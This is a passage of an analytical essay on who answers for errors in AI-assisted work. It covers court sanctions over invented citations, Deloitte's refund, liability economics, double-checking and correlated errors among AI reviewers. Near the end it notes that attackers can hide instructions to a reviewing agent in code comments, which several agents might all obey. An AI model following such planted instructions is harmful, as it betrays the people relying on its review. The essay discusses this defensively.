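| *Lacey*, May 2025 | Both firms liable for the whole $31,100 | Both firms liable for the whole $31,100 |
| *Mattox*, October 2025 | $3,000 | $1,000 for signing without review, $2,000 for a lawyer on the case who didn't sign |
| *Fenix*, December 2025 | $3,000 | $10,000 for co-counsel who signed |
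| *Couvrette*, December 2025 | Over $80,000 of costs | Over $14,000 of costs |
| *Lifetime Well*, January 2026 | $4,000 | No fine |
| *Lexos*, February 2026 | $5,000 | $3,000 each for two who signed unread, no fine for the junior associate |

The judges agreed that signing without checking is a breach, but they disagreed about how serious it is. In *Fenix* the co-counsel paid over three times as much as the drafter, because their firm had skipped its usual checks out of trust in a colleague. In *Mattox* the lawyer who had signed paid the least.

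Some of the variation makes sense if we separate fines from reimbursement. A fine is meant to deter, so it should depend on what each lawyer did, and nobody is worse off if one of them can't pay. The payments in *Lacey* and *Couvrette* reimbursed the other side for money it had spent. If the lead lawyer in *Couvrette* were insolvent, the other side would lose over $80,000, whereas in *Lacey* State Farm could have turned to the second firm. But making the local lawyer in *Couvrette* liable for the full amount of nearly $95,000, after finding them responsible for 15 per cent of it, would raise the familiar objection about minor defendants.

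### The consultancy that gave back its last instalment

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises people on benefits who miss appointments or other obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and in August a journalist passed on an academic's concerns about its references. Two of the books the report cited did not exist, and Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

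Letters the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that the argument was partly about disclosure. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte also used it to summarise a court case and complete citations. In September, Deloitte acknowledged to the finance department that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without ever telling it that AI was the cause.

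The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because that payment was for a report of professional quality and because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte repaid the money. Deloitte also corrected the report, but stood by the findings and recommendations. Its list of changes mentioned the AI that the department had approved, but not the AI used on the citations.

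The refund was about 22 per cent of the contract price. Deloitte's letters carry a notice that a statutory scheme limits its liability, but the limit seems not to have mattered because the department was asking for part of its money back, not for damages. It would have mattered more if the government had changed the benefits system because of a wrong finding and then had to undo the change.

A greater threat to Deloitte was losing future work. It had won the contract through an agreement that the Australian Department of Finance used for advisory services across government. By December the department was reviewing whether Deloitte should stay on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

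The employment department said its future consultancy contracts might include stricter rules on AI, NDTV reported. The government as a whole went further, according to Oberon Review, with a plan for new standard clauses that would keep consultants fully responsible for their services whether or not they use AI, and require them to be open about using it. The responsibility clause probably changes little, since Deloitte never argued that using AI excused its errors. The openness clause addresses what went wrong between Deloitte and its client. The law firm Mallesons summarises other model clauses for government suppliers, which cover record-keeping and ban certain AI systems throughout a supplier's chain of subcontractors. A client with enough bargaining power can thus set rules for companies it has no contract with by making its supplier responsible for their compliance.

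### Is whoever signs responsible?

The simplest rule would be that whoever signs the work answers for it. A California appeal court took this view when it ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over a brief with invented quotations. The judges reasoned that the signatory is responsible for what a brief contains, whether or not AI wrote it (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse*, 2025). Like a final arbiter, a signer gives the client someone to turn to and has a personal reason to take care.

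A signer may have to answer for work they couldn't check. The local lawyer in the Kansas case received both briefs on the day they were due. Even so, citations are unusually easy to check. At five minutes each, the 27 in Lacey's brief would have taken two and a quarter hours. Checking is much harder for a partner who has to sign a valuation that an agent reached in several thousand steps, or for an engineer who has to approve 200 changes a day. Their signatures might be only what Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review.

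The usual reply is that nobody has to sign. The Kansas judge made this point about the two senior lawyers, convincingly, since they knew they hadn't read the briefs and could have left their names off with little consequence. It is less convincing for the junior associate, who would have had to challenge a much more experienced lawyer. The court found that the associate had broken the rule but imposed no fine, which seems right. Everyone who signs has the same duty, but the penalty can depend on how free they were to refuse.

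Refusing to sign also has to be a realistic choice for the organisation. If an engineer could properly check only 20 of the day's 200 changes and refused to sign the rest, the company would have to slow down, hire more reviewers or stop requiring signatures. Dropping the requirement is the cheapest option, so a strict rule about signatures may encourage companies to do that where the law allows it.

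Leaving one's name off a document doesn't always avoid responsibility for it. K&L Gates didn't sign Lacey's brief but still became liable for the whole sum, and the court in *Mattox* fined a lawyer for a document that others had signed. Some judges now expect even the opposing side to check the cases cited. According to the ABA Journal, a court in Minneapolis found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't looked up an opponent's invented cases. A signature is therefore a good way to decide who must answer first, but others who helped cause the error shouldn't be excused just because they didn't sign.

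### When nobody has to sign

No rule requires anyone to sign most AI-assisted work, such as a consulting report or software like StrongDM's. The company that promised the work has to answer for it instead. This can be enough for a client to get its money back. In its letters to Deloitte, the employment department demanded a refund from the firm and didn't ask which consultant had approved the references.

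Joint and several responsibility works less well before the work goes out. A person who has to sign a report can refuse, but when software sends it once the checks pass, no one gets that chance. A company can restore it by naming someone who answers for each type of report and can stop one from going out, as some scientific journals do by making a named author vouch for a paper. That person couldn't read every report, but could reasonably answer for how the company tests its agents and how many errors it accepts.

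Without a contract or a signature, there may be nobody who has to pay. Suppose an agent writes market reports that a website publishes for free, with a notice that readers use them at their own risk. A shopkeeper who orders too much stock because of a wrong figure has bought nothing, so there is no price to refund and no promise to enforce. The shopkeeper could try a claim for careless misstatement, but would have to show that the website had taken responsibility for the figure, which the notice disclaims.

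## What shared liability does to effort

A company that expects to pay for an error has a reason to prevent it, so making every contributor liable for the whole loss might lead each of them to take more care.

Suppose each of the three companies behind the consulting report could run one more check on its own part of the work. Each check costs 4,000 euros and cuts the client's expected loss by 10,000 euros, for example by removing a 10 per cent chance of an error that would cost 100,000 euros, so all three checks are worth running. But if the companies split every loss equally, each would save only 3,333 euros by running its check, so it would skip it. If it bore the whole loss, it would save 10,000 euros and run the check.

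### Why no way of splitting the loss is enough

Economists call the temptation to take less care when others bear part of the cost *moral hazard*. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams where outsiders see only the joint result, not what each member did. It shows that if a rule divides exactly what such a team earns or loses among its members, it can't get all of them to put in the amount of effort that is best for the team.

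*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out a proof that the three companies can illustrate. Because nobody can see who skipped a check, each company must pay enough of any added loss to deter it from skipping its own. That takes at least 4,000 euros each, or 12,000 in total, but a skipped check adds only 10,000 to the loss. Unequal shares don't solve the problem. If two companies each bore 45 per cent of the loss, both would run their checks, but the third would save only 1,000 euros by running its own, which is less than the 4,000 needed.

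The team can avoid the problem only if its members together lose more than the error costs. For example, each member could get a fixed payment if the result reaches a target and nothing if it doesn't. Somebody outside the team then has to keep the forfeited money. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers have an advantage over partnerships, which divide everything among the people who did the work.

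The client could take this role by paying the three companies only if the report proves correct. But the client might then profit from an error, and would have little reason to point one out early. A small company might also refuse to risk its whole fee on other companies' work. Rasmusen (1987) found in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that Holmstrom's solution doesn't always work when team members dislike risk.

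### Contribution weakens the incentive, and negligence can restore it

Under joint and several liability, any of the three companies may have to pay the whole 10,000-euro loss. If contribution then splits the loss equally among them, each again saves only 3,333 euros by checking, not the full 10,000.

Abolishing contribution wouldn't solve this. If the client were equally likely to pursue any of the three companies, each would have a one-in-three chance of paying everything, or 3,333 euros on average, as before. If the client always pursued the richest company, that company would run its check and the other two would have no reason to.

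The result changes if a company is liable only when it was careless. The economic analysis of this goes back to *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980), and *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) compared the rules courts use to divide the damages. Suppose two of the companies run their checks and the third doesn't. Only the third was careless, so it can't recover anything from the others. It pays for the whole 10,000-euro increase in the loss and would have done better to spend 4,000 on the check.

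The companies can't all gain by being careless either. If all three skip their checks, they add 30,000 euros to the expected loss. No matter how a court divides that sum, at least one company pays 10,000 or more, which it could have avoided by spending 4,000 on its checks.

Several liability can give a firm less reason to take care than joint and several liability does. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes two firms that dump waste at the same site, with each firm's share of liability depending on how much it dumped. If only one firm is careless, several liability makes it pay only its own share of the extra damage, and the victim bears the rest. But this depends on how the court sets the shares. In the consulting example, the court sets them by fault, so a careful company's share is zero. A single careless company would then bear 100 per cent of the loss under either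 rule, and joint and several liability would give it no further reason to take care.

Negligence works this well only if every company can pay and courts know how much care was worth taking and who took it. Holmstrom's problem disappears only because the court can find this out and the outsider in that model can't. With AI-assisted work, a company may be able to use a log to prove that it ran a check, but proving that the check was any good is much harder.

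Strict liability doesn't have the same effect, because a careful company still has to pay. If each company bears a third of every loss, checking saves it only 3,333 euros, so it skips the check whether liability is several or joint and several. This could be a weakness of the EU's new product liability rules, though a national court would restore some of the incentive to check if it divided the cost between manufacturers by fault.

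Miceli and Segerson suggested in 1991 that each firm should instead pay for all the additional damage it causes. In Kornhauser and Revesz's waste example, the two firms would together pay more than the victim lost, which is Holmstrom's solution in another form.

### When one company can't pay

Joint and several liability can also discourage care if one contributor is insolvent. Suppose the drafting and checking companies are strictly liable in equal shares, but the drafting company has no money. The client loses 60,000 euros if the checking company takes care and 100,000 if it doesn't.

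| Checking company's assets | Liability rule | Pays if careful | Pays if careless | Saves by taking care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | Several | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 55,000 | Joint and several | 55,000 | 55,000 | 0 |
| 200,000 | Several | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 200,000 | Joint and several | 60,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |

With 200,000 euros in assets, the checking company has the best incentive to take care under joint and several liability, because it saves exactly what the client saves. With only 55,000, it loses everything whether or not it takes care, so it might as well save the effort. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, in which one party's insolvency leads another to act as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that neither rule is always better.

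Many suppliers of AI agents are young companies with few assets, so this could be a common problem. Requiring them to carry insurance would make more money available to the client. It would also encourage care, but only if insurers charged careless companies more.

### When one check would be enough

In the examples so far, each company's check has helped regardless of what the others did. In *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, Guttel, Procaccia and Winter show that the effect of shared liability on effort depends heavily on how the precautions interact. In their example, two factories beside a lake can each install a filter at a cost of 6, and contaminating the lake causes harm of 10.

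Suppose a filter at either of two factories is enough to keep the lake safe. The filter costs 6 and prevents harm of 10, so it is worth buying. But if the factories split the harm equally, each pays only 5 for the contamination, which is less than the filter costs, so neither buys one. AI-assisted work has the same problem if either of two companies could catch a wrong figure by comparing it with its source.

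Now suppose the lake is safe only if both factories have filters. Together the filters cost 12 and prevent only 10 of harm, so neither factory should buy one. But if one does, the other would be the sole polluter and have to pay the full 10, so it buys a filter too. Shared liability can therefore cause too much care as well as too little. Two companies might both pay for an expensive review of a trivial report because each is afraid of being the only one that didn't.

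Fear of excessive care was a major reason nearly 40 US states changed their rules on multiple defendants. Guttel and colleagues argue that switching to several liability doesn't solve the problem. They propose letting a company escape liability if it shows that its precaution became worthwhile only because others had taken too much care, though this might be very hard to prove.

A contract can solve the first problem by making one company responsible for running the check. If nobody runs it, that company alone has broken its promise and faces the whole loss of 10, so it has a good reason to spend 6 on the check.

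Shared responsibility may also reduce effort inside a company. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models a manager whose team can succeed only if at least two members contribute. The manager sees only whether the project succeeded and doesn't want to punish anyone who wasn't at fault. If the manager declares the whole team responsible and the project fails, the manager can't tell who should have taken the lead and so blames nobody. The members expect this and don't contribute.

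Naming one person works in this model, but only if the manager can't blame the others. Otherwise the manager again has no single person to blame, and naming someone makes no difference. This arrangement is almost the opposite of joint and several responsibility, although the client could still hold the whole company liable. The result depends on the manager's scruples, since Holmstrom's solution penalizes everyone for a bad result. It also seems wrong to promise immunity to a reviewer who notices an error and keeps quiet.

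### What happened when a bank stopped making borrowers liable for one another

Some banks that lend to poor people make the members of a group guarantee one another's loans. The banks expect neighbours to keep unreliable borrowers out, watch how the others use the money and press them to repay. Giné and Karlan tested this with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines (*Group versus Individual Liability*, 2009).

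The bank lent to women with small businesses, starting with loans of roughly $18 to $90. Each borrower belonged to a group of five within a local centre, which usually began with 15 to 30 members. If a borrower couldn't pay, the other four had to cover the debt, and if they couldn't, the whole centre had to. The experiment covered all 169 centres on the island of Leyte. The bank removed this shared liability from a randomly chosen half of them but kept the weekly meetings.

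After three years, the researchers found no change in repayment among borrowers without the guarantee, even though they monitored one another's loans less. Borrowers with weaker social ties were more likely to have repayment problems after the change. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, individual liability made existing centres 13.7 percentage points less likely to dissolve.

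The borrowers on Leyte had joined while the guarantee was in force, so groups might already have kept out the riskiest people. The bank therefore ran a second experiment, randomly assigning villages in new areas to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. Repayment did not differ significantly over two years. But the bank's staff were less willing to start groups without a guarantee, so fewer people got the chance to borrow.

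This is better evidence than a model, and it suggests that people can monitor one another much less without worse results. But the bank still assessed borrowers itself, and they still had to make their payments in front of their neighbours. The bank also knew immediately when someone missed a payment, whereas a client may rely on a wrong figure for years. Less mutual monitoring could therefore do more harm in AI-assisted work than it did on Leyte, unless somebody else found the errors.

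### Did limiting joint and several liability cause more accidents?

*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) found that American states' limits on joint and several liability were associated with falls in the rate of accidental deaths. If such liability makes people more careful, the rate should have risen. Currie and MacLeod (2008) similarly found in American birth records that complications of labour became less common after such reforms.

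In the 2012 version of their work on accidents, Carvell and colleagues argue that reform can lead *judgment-proof* parties, those too poor to pay damages, to take more care. Under several liability, a rich defendant can reduce the damages it owes by proving that a penniless party was mostly at fault, as in the empty chair problem. The poorer party is then more likely to end up in court and lose the little it has, which may give it more reason to be careful.

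A company that deploys AI agents could have the same motive to bring a small supplier into a lawsuit. But the studies compare states that chose to change their laws, and other changes in those states may explain part of the fall. Deaths and difficult births are also very different from wrong figures in a report.

### Should the user or the developer have the reason to take care?

An AI company can prevent errors by making its system more accurate, and its customer can prevent them by double-checking the output. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model how liability affects each party's effort. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false answer from an AI system.

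The paper illustrates its model with an example, whose amounts are given here in euros. A user, such as an architect, is considering a project that would earn 4,000 euros. The project has a 30 per cent chance of doing 20,000 euros of harm to other people, which would also cost the user 4,000 euros in lost reputation. An AI system recommends for or against the project. Double-checking the recommendation costs 200 euros and exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations.

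With these numbers, a user who is liable benefits from double-checking a favourable recommendation only if the system is right between about 57 and 95 per cent of the time. Below that range the user abandons the project, and above it checking isn't worth the effort. If the developer is liable, the user never double-checks, because the user risks only their reputation.

Customers can't see how much a developer spends on accuracy, so they won't pay extra for it, and a developer that isn't liable spends nothing. So when the user is liable, the user checks the system's work but the developer doesn't invest in accuracy. When the developer is liable, it invests but, in this example, the user doesn't check. User liability works out better if the system would be right less than about 83 per cent of the time without any investment, and developer liability works out better above that. The exact figure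 depends on the example's made-up numbers, but the general result is that developer liability is better once the technology is accurate enough.

Dividing the liability is a compromise, since each party then has only part of the incentive to make an effort. De Chiara and colleagues also consider letting users pass liability to the developer if they double-checked the output. This leads to more checking, but some of it may be pointless. Suppose users can prove that they checked, but nobody can prove what they found, and they have little reputation to lose. They may then check only to pass on the liability, and go ahead even if they find a hallucination. A law that rewarded companies for having a human reviewer could encourage more of what Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review.

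In this model, if users become better at spotting hallucinations, the developer faces fewer claims and may also spend too little on accuracy.

The model assumes that an agent's developer and the firm that uses it can both pay, and that they don't shift the liability by contract. But it helps explain why a client might want both to be liable, because they prevent errors in different ways.

### Feeling responsible and checking more

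People also take care because they would feel bad about an error, even if they weren't liable for it. An AI system might weaken this feeling by giving them something else to blame.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues found the opposite in four experiments with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member team that made a mistake processing bank loans, but weren't told which member had caused it. The team paired a person with either a human colleague or an AI system. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the person named in the table.

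| Mistake | Person judged | Score when paired with an AI system | Score when paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Participant | 48 | 41 |
| Loans that customers couldn't afford | Participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination, repeated | Participant | 56 | 45 |
| Discrimination | Somebody else | 64 | 55 |
| Falsified financial information | Somebody else | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | Somebody else | 65 | 54 |

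People took more responsibility when their partner was an AI system, and assigned more to others too. In the second experiment, participants rated how freely each team member could act. They thought the person had more freedom than the AI system, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Whether participants thought the AI system had a mind did not explain the effect, nor did feeling that it threatened their own worth.

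Earlier research reviewed by Nyilasy and colleagues found that people readily blame algorithms and prefer not to blame themselves. Many mock jurors in a study by Nguyen and colleagues also blamed the AI system. Since the 1960s, psychologists have described a *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people do less when others could act instead.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Much of the earlier work treated the person and the algorithm as separate rather than as a team. The new experiments compared working with an AI partner only to working with a human one, not to working alone. People might feel more responsible when working with an AI system than with a colleague, but less responsible than when working alone. When participants judged themselves, the scores with a colleague were all below 50, so part of the effect may be that a colleague is easier to blame.

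It is also unclear whether people who feel more responsible check more. The participants judged a mistake that had already happened at an imaginary bank, so they had nothing to check. A person might skim a loan application and still sincerely accept the blame if the loan goes bad. Even someone who feels fully responsible may not have time to check, like the reviewer of the frozen accounts. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that employees may take on blame for the AI system's failures, and recommend making clear who can override the system.

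A company could test how shared liability affects checking by hiding errors in AI-written reports. It would tell some reviewers that each of them is responsible for the whole report and others that each is responsible only for a share, then count how many of the errors each group found.

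## Whether several checks can replace one decision-maker

A firm without a final arbiter usually relies on several checks instead. Whether its work gets worse depends on how many errors get past every check. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's draft reports contain an error, and a careful checker catches 80 per cent of the faulty drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are faulty and the checker misses 20 of them. The firm can add a second checker and hold any report that either checker rejects.

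| Arrangement | Wrong reports released, per 1,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 20 | 2% |
| Two independent checkers who each catch 80% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Two checkers who always miss the same errors | 20 | 2% |
| Two checkers who rely on each other and each catch only 50% | 25 | 2.5% |

If two checkers work independently and each catches 80 per cent of errors, together they miss a fifth as many as one would alone. The order of the checks makes no difference, so having an arbiter check last does not in itself improve accuracy. But two checkers can miss more errors than one working alone if each takes less care because of the other. To match one checker who catches 80 per cent, each would have to catch at least about 55 per cent.

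### When people rely on each other's checks

Many hospitals have long required a nurse giving a risky medicine to have another nurse confirm the drug, the dose and the patient first. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found only 13 studies of the practice, three of them good. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 studies looked at whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

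This is too little evidence to call double-checking useless. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, defended selective double-checking in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. But the benefit may be much smaller than the calculation for independent checkers suggests. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. If an independent second nurse had caught 80 per cent of the errors the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6.

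When two nurses double-check a drug, they often don't check independently. If one says "this is five milligrams of morphine", the other may look only for confirmation. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague hindered double-checking. It also describes nurses who leave the responsibility to each other, and junior nurses who hesitate to question a senior's work. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-checking steps.

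An AI checker can face the same problem if it reads the drafting agent's explanation before it looks at the figure. It would be safer to give the checker only the client's accounts and the question, have it work out the figure itself, and then compare the two answers.

Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could make them less secure in three ways. One fault can defeat several safeguards together (common-mode error), people may take less care because others are also on duty (social shirking), and people may take more risks because they feel protected (overcompensation).

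Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking by reviewers contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Its switches were apparently upside down, and more than 100 reviewers had missed this. The case is suggestive, but the reviewers may all have had the same blind spot, and nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have done better.

In Sagan's example of shirking, a guard working alone is 75 per cent effective, and every guard becomes 15 percentage points less effective each time another joins. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) tried gentler assumptions, in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 or 5 per cent of its current level, and got very different results for the whole force.

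| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the gentler assumptions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces, but knew of no public data on how strong the effect is. A second guard helps in all three columns. The assumed fall from 80 to 50 per cent in the reports example is therefore pessimistic. If each checker's rate fell only to 65 per cent, the pair would release 12 wrong reports, compared with 20 for one checker working alone at 80 per cent.

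Overcompensation could cancel that gain. Knowing that two checks would follow, the people who run the drafting agent might stop testing it. If the share of faulty drafts then rose from 10 to just over 16 per cent, the firm would be back to 20 wrong reports. If the two checkers were fully independent and each caught 80 per cent of faulty drafts, the share would have to reach 50 per cent to produce that many.

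### When AI models miss the same errors

An AI checker may miss the same errors that another AI system makes, although it doesn't get bored or defer to a senior colleague. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

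Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. If 100 of 1,000 reports were wrong, two checkers who each missed 20 per cent of errors, with this correlation between their misses, would release about 13 of them, compared with 20 for one checker and 4 for two independent checkers.

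Researchers often convert such correlations into an *effective number of votes*, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine somewhat older models whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

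Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, because some sentences were ambiguous and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on the sentences that people mostly agreed about. People also have errors in common, and Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between four and six independent votes.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it outperformed each of its members. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

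It isn't clear how much buying the second checker from a different company helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between Google's models and a mixture of companies. Leading models and small open ones overlapped much less, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised its accuracy from 90 to 91.5 per cent, still below the three-company panel's 93.3 per cent.

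Running the same model twice can also be of some use. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 52 per cent of the combined findings from two reviews by one model appeared in both reviews. The rest appeared in only one, though some of those may have been false alarms.

A model might also rate its own work too highly, though the evidence conflicts. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found this bias in every model it tested, while *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of it among its judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused bias with quality, since a strong model may be right to rate its own answers above a weak model's.

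A checker without any such bias can still approve bad work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given those answers itself. The best remedy is probably a different kind of check. A simple program that recalculates a total from the client's accounts is unlikely to miss the same errors as a language model that reads the report.

### How reliable is a human arbiter?

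A human arbiter may catch far fewer than 80 per cent of errors. People tend to accept what a system suggests even when there is evidence against it, which is known as *automation bias*. They are also poor at watching for rare events. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people miss more signals the longer they monitor, and the decline often appears within the first half hour.

Better AI systems could make this worse. If only one draft in 100 contained an error, a reviewer might stop expecting errors and catch just 30 per cent of them. The firm would release 7 wrong reports per 1,000, which is fewer than before. But the reviewer would stop only 3, compared with 80 when drafts were worse and the reviewer was alert.

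Recent experiments suggest that how well people review work depends more on its difficulty than on whether they know AI wrote it. Rahman and colleagues describe a trial in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Telling them that a person or an AI had written it made no clear difference, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. In a smaller study of 28 students, those who knew that AI had written the code did some kinds of checking more thoroughly. A label may therefore prompt people to check more carefully, but it doesn't make a complicated change easier to understand.

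Experience may not make people better at reviewing agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites research in which individual reviewers approved more of that work and commented less over time. Yet its own data show that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026. Both findings could be true if more changes now have a human reviewer but each reviewer does less.

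A mediocre human check can be valuable if it catches different errors. Suppose an AI checker leaves 20 wrong reports and a person catches 40 per cent of those, leaving 12. That is slightly better than adding a second AI checker that catches 80 per cent of errors but has the 0.56 correlation. But the person would have to read the report itself. Someone who only reads the AI checker's findings, as one engineer at Bashi AI mainly did, is less independent, like the nurse who has already heard the name of the drug.

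### Will AI inspection overtake human code review?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should take over most code review. Human reviewers at large companies spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on it, and programmers can wait more than a day for a response. Reviewers still often miss deep errors in the code's logic. An agent can work at any hour, read the whole program and its history, run the tests and fix the errors it finds.

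Monperrus especially criticizes the common compromise in which agents write code and people must approve it, because the growing volume of code leads to the ritual review that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. Monperrus would have an independent agent approve routine changes, and have people approve only high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code that needs a legally accountable person.

The criticism of human review is convincing, but the evidence that agents do better is less direct. Monperrus doesn't report a new trial comparing AI reviewers with human ones. The paper notes that agents solve more than 80 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, but those faults have already been described, whereas a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has reported. It also cites studies in which AI comments were about as good as those of trained reviewers.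 Models have improved a lot since those studies, so AI reviewers may well be better than human ones at finding ordinary coding errors by now.

The objection about common errors is harder to answer. Monperrus accepts that a reviewing agent may miss the kinds of fault that a similar agent introduces, and suggests requiring several agents to agree. The findings of Kohli and of Hossain and colleagues suggest that their agreement would be worth much less than it appears. Monperrus also acknowledges that there is no complete defence against an attacker who hides instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment. Several agents might all follow the same hidden instruction, whereas a human reader would probably find it odd.

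Review also helps people understand the software they maintain. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, some developers fear losing that understanding, which they would need when an agent can't fix a fault. Monperrus replies that agents can explain the code on request, but admits that teams would lose some informal learning. *3100 Opinions* concludes that the effect of AI depends on a team's expertise and how the team organises review, so the same tool might have opposite effects on a team of experts and a team of beginners.

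Rahman and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that when peers review code, one author's responsibility becomes the team's, and that an AI reviewer disrupts this because it can't share the responsibility. This, along with reviewers' worry about unclear ownership, seems a good reason to name an owner for each part of the software, but not to make the owner read every line.

AI inspection will probably overtake human review at finding faults in routine code, if it hasn't already. Human review would still help, because even a worse reviewer can catch faults that the agents miss. Whether it is worth an engineer's time depends on how much damage a fault could do, so Monperrus's exception for high-risk changes is sensible.

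### Majority, unanimity or a veto

With several checkers, a firm has to decide how many must approve a report before it goes out. Requiring more approvals lets through fewer errors but holds up more good work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and three independent checkers each catch 80 per cent of the wrong reports and reject 5 per cent of the good ones.

| Rule | Wrong reports released | Good reports held |
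|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 20 | 45 |
| At least two of three must approve | 10 | 7 |
| All three must approve, so any one can veto | 1 | 128 |
| One approval is enough | 49 | 0 |

A majority vote stops more wrong reports than a single checker and holds fewer good ones. The unanimous rule stops about ten more wrong reports than the majority rule, but holds about 122 more good ones. The unanimous rule is therefore worthwhile if releasing a wrong report costs more than about 13 times as much as needlessly holding a good one. An error that could cost a client 100,000 euros easily meets that threshold, but a typing error in a newsletter may not.

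Unanimity and a veto give the same result only if every reviewer answers. If three busy reviewers each independently ignore a quarter of the reports, only 42 per cent will get three answers. The rest have to wait if approval must be unanimous, but under a veto rule that treats silence as consent, they can go out before all three reviewers have read them. A firm that wants people to look at its reports should require their approval rather than just let them object.

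If checkers often raise false alarms, giving each one a veto holds up many good reports. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports "systematic overcorrection" by AI systems that judge whether code meets its requirements. If each checker rejected 20 per cent of good reports instead of 5 per cent, a veto would hold up 439 of the 900 good reports, while a majority vote would hold up 94. People might then start overriding the vetoes without reading the reasons.

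These figures also assume that the checkers make their mistakes independently. If the three checkers always gave the same answer, every rule would release 20 wrong reports and hold 45 good ones. With real AI models, a unanimous vote would probably release considerably more than one wrong report in 1,000.

More elaborate voting doesn't help much. Kohli tried several methods, including giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and the best reliable one closed only 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing voting rules on a small set of examples with known answers. When they did this for eight collections of factual claims, their procedure selected a plain majority vote every time.

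### What checks do not supply

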